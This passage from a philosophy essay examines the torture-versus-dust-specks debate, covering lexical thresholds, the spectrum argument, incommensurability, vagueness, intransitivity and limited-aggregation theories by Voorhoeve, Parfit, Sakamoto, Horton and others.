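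Ranking outcomes by these pairs satisfies almost every axiom behind the sum rule. We can compare any two pairs (completeness), and the comparison is transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is. An extra speck always makes an outcome worse (Pareto), and it doesn't matter who gets it (anonymity). Adding the same pair to both sides of a comparison never changes the result (separability), and neither does copying both populations (replication invariance). We can rank gambles by the expected value of each number in the pair. Mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others then leaves their order unchanged (independence), and ex ante Pareto holds as long as people's own prospects are ranked in the same way. The bounded rule for specks violated ex ante Pareto, separability and replication invariance, so ranking by pairs is a considerable improvement.

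Continuity is the axiom that fails. A one-in-a-trillion chance of torture is (0.0000000002, 0), which is worse than a certain speck, and any smaller nonzero chance would still be worse. The earlier argument about Ana and the lottery therefore fails at its first step, because a lottery in which one person is tortured is never better for each person than a speck, however large the population.

A cruder version makes torture infinitely bad on the same scale as specks. Bentham's Bulldog expects critics to take this position in response to the argument that infinitely many mild pains are worse than one intense pain, because the mild pains are infinitely bad and the intense one only finitely bad. He objects that a graph of badness against intensity would then have to jump from a finite value to infinity at some point. Infinite badness also makes it impossible to rank tortures by number or probability.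 Two tortures are only as bad as one, and, as Nebel points out about infinite goods, every chance above zero has the same infinite expected value. Pairs avoid both problems, because two tortures, at (400, 0), are worse than one, at (200, 0), and a 99% chance of torture, at (198, 0), is worse than a 1% chance, at (2, 0).

But pairs require a line between serious and trivial harms, and harms above the line still add up. If a broken finger is (0.01, 0), then 20,001 broken fingers are worse than fifty years of torture. Someone who finds this as hard to believe as the original verdict can move the line up until broken fingers fall below it. Wherever the line is, though, one harm just above it is worse than any number just below it.

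### The spectrum argument

The spectrum argument turns this difficulty into a proof that enough specks are worse than torture. Norcross's chain from deaths to broken legs to headaches was a short version with large gaps, while the version in Bentham's Bulldog's post uses much smaller steps. We start with one person's torture and replace it with a slightly less intense pain, perhaps undetectably so, for 100,000 people. We then replace each of those pains with a slightly milder one for another 100,000 people, and so on. Suppose a thousand steps take us from torture to a speck.

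| Steps taken | Pain | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Torture | 1 |
| 1 | Almost exactly as intense | 100,000 |
| 2 | Very slightly milder again | 10 billion |
| 500 | Somewhere in the middle | 10^2,500 |
| 1,000 | A speck | 10^5,000 |

If every step makes things worse, the specks at the end are worse than the torture at the start. The final number of people, which has about 5,000 digits, is negligible compared with 3^^^3.

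The post names two premises:

- Replacement: if we make some suffering a tiny bit less intense and inflict it on 100,000 times as many people, things get worse.
- Transitivity: the axiom from the earlier table, applied to "worse than".

Neither premise involves a total, a utility function or a risk. When a reader asked whether everyone has to accept utilitarianism, Bentham's Bulldog replied in a follow-up post, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, that none of the arguments takes utilitarianism as a premise. This is correct for the spectrum argument, which doesn't use continuity either, so rejecting continuity doesn't refute it. Anyone who holds the lexical view has to reject Replacement at the step that crosses the view's line.

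The argument also works only if a finite number of small steps leads from torture to a speck. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, calls the matching assumption about welfare levels Finite Fine-grainedness. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates it with hot water. If boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture, then putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse, putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees is worse still, and so on until the water is only mildly uncomfortable.

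One commenter denied that pain forms a smooth series of this kind, arguing that a speck triggers low-threshold nerve fibers whose signals the brain mostly filters out, while torture triggers other fibers and puts the brain into a different state. The commenter compared this to raindrops, since a trillion of them at 20°C never add up to a bolt of plasma at 10,000°C. But a stubbed toe also triggers pain fibers, so this boundary would make one stubbed toe worse than any number of specks and leave stubbed toes on the same side as torture. The raindrop analogy also relies on temperature, which doesn't add up across drops the way heat does. A trillion raindrops can hold far more heat than a small bolt of plasma. Defenders of the argument agree that no number of specks makes anyone feel agony. They are asking how bad the whole outcome is, and the analogy doesn't show whether badness adds up as heat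 does.

Magnus Vinding, who defends lexical views, makes a better point against the water example in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020). He argues that such views concern how an experience feels, not the stimulus that causes it, so they don't have to imply that anything special happens at a particular temperature. A fall of a hundredth of a degree might occasionally make an unbearable pain bearable. The argument can avoid this reply if each step reduces the intensity of the pain rather than the temperature. It can also be set within one life, as in a version Vinding describes in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (2022), where each pain is slightly milder than the last and lasts much longer.

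Bentham's Bulldog uses duration to argue further against rejecting Replacement. Suppose a critic says that one ten-minute pain at some level is worse than any number of ten-minute pains at the next level down. We can replace the original pain with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that are one second shorter, then replace each of those with 100,000 that are another second shorter, and so on. After 599 steps there are 10^2,995 pains lasting one second each. Finally, we replace each of these with a ten-minute pain at the next level down. If each change made things worse, then by transitivity some number of ten-minute pains at the lower level is worse than the original pain after all.

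The critic must therefore say that one of these changes didn't make things worse. Either it is no worse for 100,000 people to be in pain for 9 minutes and 59 seconds than for one person to be in the same pain for ten minutes, or making a pain last 600 times as long doesn't outweigh an undetectable drop in its intensity. Both claims are much harder to believe than the general claim that torture and specks differ in kind.

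### The break between neighbors

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that some break of this sort is unavoidable. They write about goods, but the results also hold for harms if we read "better" as "worse". One harm is strongly superior to another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of instances of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of instances, perhaps a large one, is worse than any number of the other. Their main result assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive:

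In any finite sequence whose first member is weakly superior to its last, some member is weakly superior to the one immediately after it.

Suppose ten tortures are worse than any number of specks, and consider a harm in between, such as a broken leg. If ten tortures are also worse than any number of broken legs, the break lies between torture and broken legs. If they aren't, then by completeness some number of broken legs, say a billion, is at least as bad as ten tortures. By transitivity, a billion broken legs are worse than any number of specks, so the break lies between broken legs and specks. In a longer sequence, we can repeat this reasoning until we find the break between two neighboring harms.

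Given separability, if some number of one harm is worse than any number of a lesser harm, then so is a single instance of it. Suppose that ten tortures are worse than any number of broken legs, but a million broken legs are at least as bad as one torture. By separability, we can replace the tortures one at a time with a million broken legs each, without ever making things better. Ten million broken legs are then at least as bad as ten tortures, which contradicts the assumption. Karsten Klint Jensen used this reasoning to prove that weak superiority implies strong superiority. Anyone who thinks torture is worse than any number of trivial harms, and who keeps completeness, transitivity and separability, must therefore believe that at some point in the spectrum, one person's pain is worse than an almost identical pain for any number of people.

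#### Where a capped rule stops the argument

Rules that give each further victim less weight violate separability, so they can avoid strong breaks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with objects whose first instances have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further instance adds half as much as the one before. Applied to injuries, the numbers are:

| Injury | One victim | Two victims | Limit for any number |
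|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Broken finger | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Bruise | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One broken leg is worse than any number of bruises. But enough broken fingers are worse than a broken leg, and enough bruises are worse than a broken finger, so no injury is strongly superior to the next. If we start the spectrum argument with one broken leg, Replacement holds at the first step, since three broken fingers, with a badness of 5.25, are worse than the leg. It fails at the next step, because no number of bruises is worse than three broken fingers. A rule that ranks injuries this way accepts a replacement when few people are suffering but rejects the same replacement when many are.

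The earlier rule, which caps the combined badness of all trivial harms at 100, violates Replacement at the step where the sequence passes from serious harms to trivial ones. If the mildest serious harm has a badness of 1, enough trivial harms outweigh one case of it, but no number of them outweighs a hundred cases, and by that step the sequence contains far more than a hundred victims.

In an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concluded that the unavoidable breaks are less drastic than other philosophers had suggested. This is right under a capped rule, since two neighboring harms can differ only slightly when one person suffers each. In *Value Superiority*, they say we can respond to their result by concluding that no good is superior to another, or by accepting superiority but no longer thinking of it as a radical difference in value. They find superiority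 easier to accept when well-being consists of several things, such as achievement and friendship, than when two pleasures differ slightly in intensity. The pains in the torture spectrum differ slightly in intensity, so it is one of the harder cases for a believer in superiority.

### Harms that we cannot rank

Nebel keeps separability and transitivity but rejects completeness. He argues that some pairs of outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. His example is the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*, neither of which seems better. If they were equally good, adding a great song to *Revolver* would make it the better album, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

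His lexical-threshold view compares pairs of numbers using two thresholds. One is the amount of serious harm that we must exceed to outweigh any amount of trivial harm. The other fixes how much trivial harm a smaller amount of serious harm can outweigh. For example, set the thresholds at 1,000 hours of agony and 1 billion headaches. If one outcome contains more agony and the other more headaches, then:

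- More than 1,000 extra hours of agony are worse than any number of headaches.
- Ten extra hours of agony are worse than any number of headaches below 10 million.
- Ten extra hours of agony are incommensurable with 10 million headaches or more, however many there are.

Fifty years of torture, at about 438,000 hours, easily passes the threshold. In smaller cases, the view is more permissive than a simple lexical ranking. Nebel imagines a choice between sparing a prisoner a few hours of agony and curing many people's minor headaches. If there are enough headaches, he thinks either choice would be permissible. But if we could spare the prisoner a whole year of agony, he thinks curing the headaches instead would be wrong.

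The view is still quite extreme in one respect, because no number of headaches is worse than even a second of agony. Nebel accepts this and argues that anyone who wants to avoid the original verdict must accept it too, given separability and transitivity. He also concedes that the spectrum still contains a weaker kind of break, a point at which no number of people in a slightly milder pain is worse than one person in the pain before it, though they need not be better either. Simon Knutsson restates a related definition from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz for harms, on which one harm is "minimally" lexically worse than another if there is some amount of the first that no amount of the second is worse than.

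Parfit used incommensurability, which he called imprecision, to resist a similar argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Being a writer might be no better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer. Yet being the more successful writer is clearly better than being the less successful one. "Not better than" is therefore not transitive, so the last outcome in a chain can be worse than the first even if no outcome is worse than the one before it. As Arrhenius explains, Parfit's imprecision comes from a conflict between values, in this case between the quality of people's lives and the quantity of well-being. Arrhenius thinks this reply might work if lives lose some of the best things along the way, but finds it far from obvious. The reply is harder to apply to pain, where a step may change only the number of victims and, slightly, the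 intensity of their pain.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that incommensurability formally blocks the argument, but find that it must be "radical". Ordinary incommensurability ends when one side improves enough. If *Revolver* gained twenty great songs and *Rubber Soul* lost half of its own, few people would still hesitate between them. In the spectrum, a million people in one pain would have to stay incommensurable with a billion, a trillion or even 3^^^3 people in an almost identical pain. In a footnote to the same chapter, Nebel says he has since come to doubt that incommensurability is possible.

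### Is the break only vague?

A different reply compares the spectrum with the sorites paradox. Imagine a line of 1,000 people, each a millimeter shorter than the one before. The first is 2.5 meters tall. A millimeter can't make the difference between being tall and not being tall, so it seems to follow that the last person, at about 1.5 meters, is tall. Philosophers disagree about where this argument goes wrong, but they generally blame the vagueness of "tall". The spectrum argument may go wrong in the same way, because the point where torture ends is also vague.

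*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) gives the most careful defense of this reply. Its main example is about ecstatic pleasures but can easily be adapted to pain. One outcome "outdoes" another if it has at least as many people in agony and more pain in total. At each step of the spectrum, the next outcome seems to outdo the one before, since the pain is hardly any milder and far more people suffer it. But the specks at the end don't outdo the torture, because nobody with a speck is in agony.

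On one common theory of vagueness, we should consider every reasonable way of making "agony" precise. Suppose the line could fall at any of 200 places in the spectrum. Exactly one step fails wherever we draw it, so each of the 200 doubtful steps holds on 199 of the 200 ways of drawing the line, which explains why they all seem true. But the conclusion that the specks outdo the torture is false on all 200. If "worse than" works at all like "outdoes", we can explain why Replacement is so convincing without accepting that the specks are worse than the torture.

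Parfit and the philosopher Stuart Rachels objected that the two arguments have different structures, because steps in a sorites supposedly make no difference, while each step in the spectrum supposedly makes things worse. The philosopher Larry Temkin added that a sorites about height moves gradually away from tallness, whereas the spectrum moves through worse and worse outcomes and ends with one that isn't worse than the torture. Thomas replies that both points apply equally to "outdoes", where vagueness is plainly the explanation. The number of ways of drawing the line on which an outcome outdoes the torture changes gradually along the spectrum.

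Thomas also thinks that incommensurability must be combined with vagueness to explain our intuitions. If two neighboring outcomes are merely incommensurable, it is unclear why almost everyone feels that the one with more victims is worse and nobody feels the opposite. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest instead that some populations in Parfit's sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and that "almost better", unlike "better", isn't transitive.

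Critics of the vagueness reply doubt that something so important can depend on a vague boundary. Bentham's Bulldog says it can't be vague whether a pain is infinitely bad. Nebel answers that ordinary morality often gives great weight to vague conditions, such as whether a patient's consent was informed and freely given. He adds that the sum rule has a similar problem. In a series of lives, each with a nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before, a life worth living comes at some point just before a life that isn't, so any number of lives like the first is better than any number like the second.

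The comparison only partly helps, because under the sum rule the two lives on either side of that boundary differ in value by a nanosecond of pleasure, whereas on the lexical view one pain just above the line is worse than 3^^^3 pains just below it. Vagueness can explain why nobody can locate the line, but it doesn't reduce the difference in badness across it. This objection is close to Handfield and Rabinowicz's criticism that the indeterminacy, like the incommensurability, has to be radical.

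### Denying transitivity

Temkin and Rachels draw the much more surprising conclusion that spectrum arguments give us reason to reject transitivity. Each step could then make things worse, and the torture could still be worse than the specks, so "worse than" would go around in a circle.

Suppose one torture is better than a huge number of moderate pains, the moderate pains are better than an even larger number of specks, and the specks are better than the torture. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this cycle conflicts with an obvious principle, which the post calls dominance. It holds that if one world is better than another in each of two unrelated parts, it is better overall. Imagine two worlds, each with two distant galaxies.

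| | Galaxy 1 | Galaxy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A | One torture | Moderate pains |
| World B | Moderate pains | Specks |

World A is better in both galaxies, so it should be better overall. But by anonymity, it makes no difference which galaxy's inhabitants have which harms. If we swap the specks and the moderate pains in World B, Galaxy 2 has the same moderate pains in both worlds, while Galaxy 1 has a torture in World A and only specks in World B. World B should then be better overall.

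People with circular preferences are also vulnerable to a "money pump". Someone with this ranking who starts with the moderate pains would pay a cent to exchange them for the torture, another to exchange the torture for the specks, and a third to exchange the specks for the moderate pains. They would then be back where they started, three cents poorer, and the cycle could repeat. They could avoid this by refusing a trade because of trades they have already made or expect to be offered, but Bentham's Bulldog finds it implausible that the comparison between two outcomes should depend on other trades. The money pump is weaker evidence than the example of the two galaxies, because it concerns how a person should choose and doesn't directly show which outcomes are worse.

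One defense of cycles is that an outcome's value depends on the alternatives. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this idea gives very limited support to intransitivity, since on its most plausible interpretations it makes cycles possible but gives no reason to think that there are any. Nebel (2018) considers sequences that mix good and bad experiences, where the reasoning used against transitivity implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that isn't good. That makes it hard to see how "better" could guide choices.

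Giving up transitivity doesn't even remove the sharp break, as Theron Pummer points out in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*. Without using transitivity, we can compare each pain in the spectrum directly with the one torture and ask whether enough people suffering that pain would be worse. The answer is yes for the pain just below torture and, according to the critic, no for specks. Somewhere in between there must be two neighboring pains that nobody could tell apart, even though enough people suffering one would be worse than the torture and no number suffering the other would be. Pummer concludes that we have strong independent reason to reject the combination of claims that conflicts with transitivity, so the conflict gives us no strong reason to abandon transitivity.

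## Can a theory add up serious harms and ignore trivial ones?

Lexical views draw one fixed line between serious and trivial harms, whereas under limited aggregation the line depends on the case. Lesser harms add up against a greater one only when they are close enough to it in severity, so headaches can count against an earache but not against a death. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other*, and the philosopher Frances Kamm has defended similar ones since the 1990s.

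The view's appeal comes from two judgments. Suppose the manager of a health system can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic. Many people think that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should come first. But they would save the life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache for a day. Utilitarians and prioritarians let large enough numbers outweigh the life in both cases, while someone who always helps the worst-off person saves the life in both. Kelleher (2014) notes in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation* that most non-consequentialists treat the two cases differently and defend doing so largely by intuition.

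### Which claims count?

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls the principle behind these judgments Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has three parts:

- Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
- A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
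- We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, and that claims to be spared death, paraplegia and a headache have strengths of 100, 40 and 0.001. A claim competing with a claim to be spared death then needs a strength of at least 10 to count. Three claims to be spared paraplegia meet this threshold and outweigh one death, because their combined strength is 120. A trillion headaches have a combined strength of a billion, but none of them counts because each falls below the threshold.

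Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, locates the cutoff by asking how far people may favor themselves. If your medicine could either keep you from becoming paraplegic or save a stranger's life, giving it to the stranger would be admirable but not required, so paraplegia is relevant to death. It would be wrong to cure your own headache and let the stranger die, so a headache isn't. By the same test, a speck is irrelevant to fifty years of torture, but losing both legs probably isn't, so enough people losing their legs could still outweigh the torture.

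John Halstead objects that this cutoff is ad hoc, and that asking whether one person may put a headache before a stranger's life already assumes that we should compare claims one at a time. Voorhoeve replies that he assumes such comparisons matter, rather than using the test to justify them. He uses it to identify the cases where ignoring them would be worst, because even the person with the weaker claim couldn't decently put it first. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but a utilitarian will reject the test because it weighs one speck against the whole torture, even though no single speck frees the victim.

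Another critic, Daniel Hausman, points out that every public health system spends money on minor ailments. Voorhoeve answers that a common cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and that people may pay more into a system that also covers minor ailments, so that treating them takes nothing from the dying. When minor and serious ailments do compete for funds, the public can react as the principle predicts. In 1990, officials in Oregon used cost-effectiveness to set priorities for Medicaid, the public health program for poor Americans, and caused outrage by recommending that tooth capping rank ahead of treatment for appendicitis.

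### Parfit's iteration argument

Parfit argued in *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003) that ignoring small benefits makes everyone worse off if we do it often enough. In a community of a million people, we might have to choose, once for each member, between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. On a relevance view, we should choose the year every time, because a minute is trivial compared with a year.

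After a million choices, each person has gained one year and missed 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Likewise, if we always spare one person a year of pain instead of sparing each of the others a minute of it, everyone ends up with about 0.9 years more pain than necessary.

A defender can agree that the whole series is wrong but deny that any single choice in it is wrong, just as one dose of a painkiller can be harmless although fifty are fatal. But the fiftieth dose is dangerous because of the forty-nine before it, whereas the last of Parfit's choices has exactly the same effects as the first.

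In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) raises a related challenge about risk and repeated decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the real conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about when we may favor ourselves.

We can also treat the series as a single choice between two policies. Everyone then has a claim to the extra 0.9 years and nobody has a claim on the other side, so on the relevance view we should give the minutes. Similarly, in a shorter series, giving a year to each of 100,000 people means that the other 900,000 each miss out on about 69 days, which is no longer trivial compared with a year. This reply avoids the bad result, but it makes whether we should give someone a year now depend on how many similar choices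 we expect to make later.

Parfit's example works well because minutes of life clearly add up within one life, while it is less clear that specks do. Suppose that, in the world of ten million people, we spare each person in turn from torture by giving everyone else a speck. Each person gets 9,999,999 specks, or about 340 a day for eighty years. By the earlier figures, this is five times as bad as the torture. Yet many people would choose it over fifty years of agony, and they could fairly conclude that the figures understate how bad torture is. With a billion people, however, each person would get a speck every two and a half seconds for life, and the choice is much less obvious.

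### From one refusal to absolute priority

The iteration argument concerns a sequence of acts, but a similar result holds for the ranking of outcomes. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) consider the view that tiny gains to well-off people, however many there are, cannot justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. They prove that anyone who holds this view and accepts replication invariance, along with some standard axioms, must give the worst-off absolute priority. Even a tiny gain to the worst-off person then justifies a substantial loss to any number of well-off people.

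Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with 500 people, 100 with a well-being of 0 and 400 with a well-being of 200. Suppose it is always an improvement to raise one of the worst-off people by 3 while lowering each of the best-off by 1, however many best-off people there are. We take this step once for each of the 100 worst-off people.

| Steps taken | The 100 poor people | The 400 rich people |
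|---|---|---|
| 0 | All at 0 | 200 |
| 1 | One at 3, the rest at 0 | 199 |
| 2 | Two at 3, the rest at 0 | 198 |
| 100 | All at 3 | 100 |

By transitivity, the last outcome is better than the first. Both outcomes consist of a hundred copies of a group of five. By replication invariance, a group with one person at 3 and four at 100 is therefore better than a group with one person at 0 and four at 200. So a gain of 3 for one person outweighs a loss of 100 for each of the other four.

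The same steps work with four million rich people for every poor one instead of four, because the assumption holds for any number. We can also shrink the gain by using the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total, doesn't make things worse. With a thousand copies of each group, we can share each gain of 3 among a thousand poor people, who get 0.003 each. After a hundred steps, every poor person has gained 0.3 and every rich person has lost 100.

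The judgment about torture has the same effect. Suppose there are half a million groups, each with one torture victim at −100 and any number of people at 100. We rescue the victims one at a time. Each rescue inflicts a speck on everyone who isn't being tortured and brings the victim up to their level. If one torture is worse than any number of specks, every rescue is an improvement. After half a million rescues, everyone is at 50, and this is better than where we started. By replication invariance, the same is true of a single group, so anyone who refuses to add up specks must accept halving the well-being of any number of people, from 100 to 50, to prevent one torture.

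Some opponents of the sum rule will welcome that conclusion, but the theorem also leads to maximin, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person's level, or to a rule that agrees with maximin whenever the worst-off levels in two outcomes differ. Maximin violates Pareto because it ignores everyone else, while leximin, described earlier, satisfies Pareto because it breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that leximin is the only rule compatible with anonymity, Pareto, transitivity, replication invariance and a strong ban on aggregation that applies at every level of well-being.

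One way to avoid this result is to add only among people below a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rules that first add up everyone's shortfall from the line, with priority to the poorest, and use the well-being of people above it only to break ties. These rules satisfy Pareto, transitivity and replication invariance. But with the line at 20, under these rules it would be better to lower everyone else from 100 to 20 if that raised one person from 19 to 19.0001. Lexical views have the same problem, except that their break lies between kinds of harm instead of between levels of well-being.

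### What if we drop replication invariance?

The rule that doubles a person's weight with each step down the ranking avoids the theorem by violating replication invariance. It becomes more averse to inequality as the population grows. Fleurbaey and colleagues concede that this might make sense, since the same inequality in a larger population leaves more people badly off, but they find replication invariance compelling and doubt that giving it up is a promising solution.

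Sakamoto shows that giving it up isn't enough if small losses can also be outweighed by large gains to some fixed number of people. The proof combines two principles:

- Non-aggregation: a large gain for a very badly off person outweighs a small loss for each of any number of very well-off people.
- Quantitative aggregation: a small loss for one person is outweighed by larger gains for some fixed number of others, whatever the size of the population.

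Suppose a gain of 10 counts as large, a loss of 1 counts as small, and gains of 3 for three people outweigh a loss of 1 for one person. We start with 4 poor people at 10 and 132 rich people at 100.

| | 4 poor people | 132 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After 4 uses of non-aggregation | 20 | 96 |
| After 44 uses of quantitative aggregation | 9 | 99 |

Non-aggregation lets us raise each poor person in turn by 10, lowering every rich person by 1 each time. Quantitative aggregation then lets us take 1 from a poor person and give 3 to each of three rich people. We do this eleven times for each poor person, choosing three new rich people every time, until all 132 rich people have gained 3. No step made things worse, so by transitivity the final outcome is at least as good as the first. But everyone is worse off than at the start, which contradicts Pareto.

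A typical relevance view accepts both kinds of step. A loss of 1 for someone near 100 is trivial compared with a gain of 10 for someone at 10, while gains of 3 are large enough to count against a loss of 1. The example is therefore a problem for limited aggregation, not only for an unusual pair of principles.

### Counting shares of the population

Sakamoto's solution is to require large gains for a sufficient proportion of the population rather than for a fixed number of people. This ratio principle is consistent with non-aggregation, Pareto, anonymity, transitivity and the Pigou-Dalton principle if we give up replication invariance.

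Rules that weight people by rank don't satisfy the ratio principle, because the better-off majority in a large population gets almost no weight. This happens even if each person counts only 1% less than the next worse-off person. Sakamoto applies this 1% rule to the square root of well-being and compares two populations of a million people. In the first, everyone has a well-being of 100. In the second, one person is at 90, 999 are at 100 and the other 999,000 are at 300. Under this rule, the first population is better, so one person's loss of 10 outweighs a tripling of well-being for almost everyone.

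The rule that Sakamoto recommends instead is a mixture of a total and an average:

value = λ × (total shortfall below a threshold, counted as negative) + (1 − λ) × (average well-being)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the size of the population. If someone below the threshold gains, the total shortfall falls by the full amount. A gain for someone above it affects only the average, so its effect gets smaller as the population grows.

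Suppose λ is 0.2, the threshold is 20, and everyone is at 100. Torturing one person creates a shortfall of 120 and lowers the value by at least 24. A speck for every person alive lowers the average by 0.0001 and the value by 0.00008, so the specks would not be as bad as the torture, however many people got one. The rule is still not absolute, because reducing everyone from 100 to 60 would lower the value by 32, which is worse than the torture.

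This is an achievement because most rules that avoid the torture verdict either give some people absolute priority or make each additional speck count for less. For a fixed number of people, Sakamoto's rule applies the same curve to everyone's well-being and adds up the results, so it also satisfies separability. But the curve changes with population size, which replication invariance forbids.

With λ at ½, a village with one person at 19 and 999 at 110 ranks above a village with one person at 20 and 999 at 100. If we combine a hundred copies of each village into a town, the ranking of the two towns is reversed, because the shortfalls add up to 100 while the averages stay the same. A government that judged the villages together would therefore reject the option that a council judging them separately would choose for every one.

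The answer to the specks objection also depends on the victims being well off. If everyone has a welfare level of 19 instead of 100, each speck adds to the total shortfall, and the break-even number is 2 million again.

Sakamoto acknowledges a different problem, named after Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With λ at 0.2 and the threshold at 0, the rule ranks a nation with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above one with that person at 0 and everyone else at 100. Capping how much each person's well-being can count would prevent this, but large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

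### Letting the answer depend on the options

Most defenders of limited aggregation instead treat it as a theory of what we should do in a given choice, not as a ranking of outcomes. That change doesn't help by itself. Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine that all 101 outcomes in their example are available at once. If an option is wrong whenever another available option is better in a pairwise comparison, then no option is permissible, because each of the first hundred is worse than the next in the sequence and the last is worse than the first.

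They illustrate the escape with a model based on complaints, which they trace to Nagel and Scanlon. A person's complaint about an outcome is how far it falls short of what they could have had, measured here in square roots of well-being to give priority to the worse off. Of two outcomes, we choose the one whose largest complaint is smaller.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 15 |
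| Y | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 25 |

X beats Y, because Ben's complaint about Y is 1 while Cat's complaint about X is only 0.25. Y beats Z, because Ana's complaint about Z is 1 and Cat's complaint about Y is 0.88. But Z beats X, because Cat's complaint about X is now 1.13, more than anyone's complaint about Z.

The model can avoid this cycle by measuring each complaint against the best that the person could get from any available option. With all three outcomes available, Y wins. X has the largest complaint, at 1.13. The largest complaints in Y and Z are both 1, but Y's next largest is smaller than Z's. If Z becomes unavailable, however, X wins, so removing an option that we weren't going to choose changes what we should choose.

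This violates a condition economists call Alpha, which requires an option that is permissible among many to stay permissible when some of the others are removed. If the theory must also satisfy Alpha, the impossibility returns. Two of the three authors think a theory of permissibility should satisfy Alpha, and the third thinks it doesn't have to.

The same is true of relevance views. In Voorhoeve's example, a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. If we can save only one of the three groups, we should prevent the paraplegia, because the death makes the fingers irrelevant. If nobody is dying, we should save the fingers.

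Norcross, Parfit and Halstead find this perplexing because someone choosing between the paraplegia and the fingers would have to find out whether a dying person could be saved instead, despite having no intention of saving that person. They also ask how respect for a dying person could require us to help a different group and leave that person to die.

Voorhoeve replies with an example about a promise. The government asks for volunteers to house asylum seekers, and you may decline because you value your privacy. Then a friend asks to stay in your spare room, as you once promised he could. You may not break the promise just to be alone, but you may break it to house an asylum seeker. So whether you may live alone depends on your friend's request, even if you turn him down to house an asylum seeker. In the same way, the dying person's claim can rule out saving fingers without requiring us to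 save that person.

The example shows that this pattern is common in ordinary morality. Kelleher adds Hausman's point that transitivity applies to preferences over one set of options. Choosing differently when a third pie is on the menu therefore doesn't violate transitivity. But a promise affects which acts are wrong, not how good their results are, whereas the objection to the sum rule was about which outcome is worse.

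*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a manuscript critical of limited aggregation, develops this problem with an example. A stagehand collapses just before an opera, and helping would delay the show by a few minutes for a googol (10^100) viewers. On a relevance view, we should help. But how much does the same delay matter in itself, if it happens because the stage manager was chatting?

If the importance of the delay depends on the alternatives, it is hard to see why. A leaking sink matters more than a wobbly table even when the sink costs too much to fix. If the delay matters enormously, our sense that it is unimportant is badly mistaken, and we have less reason to trust our intuition about the stagehand. If it hardly matters, small harms don't add up even when nothing serious competes with them, and limited aggregation doesn't explain why.

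The manuscript concludes that the moral importance of what happens to different people never adds up, just as two slow runners' sprinting abilities don't combine to match Usain Bolt's. A defender of limited aggregation could instead accept that the delay is enormously bad and say that we should help the stagehand anyway. The defender would be consistent, but would agree with the utilitarian about how bad the outcomes are.

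### Horton's merged groups

Horton raised a further problem in 2018, and *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates it with hospital wards. The four harms in the example, from most to least severe, are death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Each is twice as bad as the next, and two harms are relevant to each other if they are at most two places apart. Five lost limbs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingers can.

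Ward A contains one dying person, and Ward B contains a thousand people who will each lose a finger. We can treat only one ward, and we choose A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward B. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five lost limbs outweigh the death. With the death offset, the thousand lost fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia, so we should switch to Ward B. Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd, since Ward A gained more patients than Ward B, and with worse injuries.

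A version that stays with Ward A has a different problem. Suppose that the patients are in four separate groups.

| Choice | Winner |
|---|---|
| One death or five lost limbs | The limbs |
| A hundred cases of paraplegia or a thousand lost fingers | The fingers |
| Both losing groups or both winning groups | The losing groups |

Hart shows that no relevance view can avoid such reversals. Under the original pairing, the death and the hundred cases of paraplegia are both outweighed. If we pair the groups differently, the death outweighs the fingers and the paraplegia outweighs the five limbs. Any verdict about the merged groups therefore conflicts with one of the pairings.

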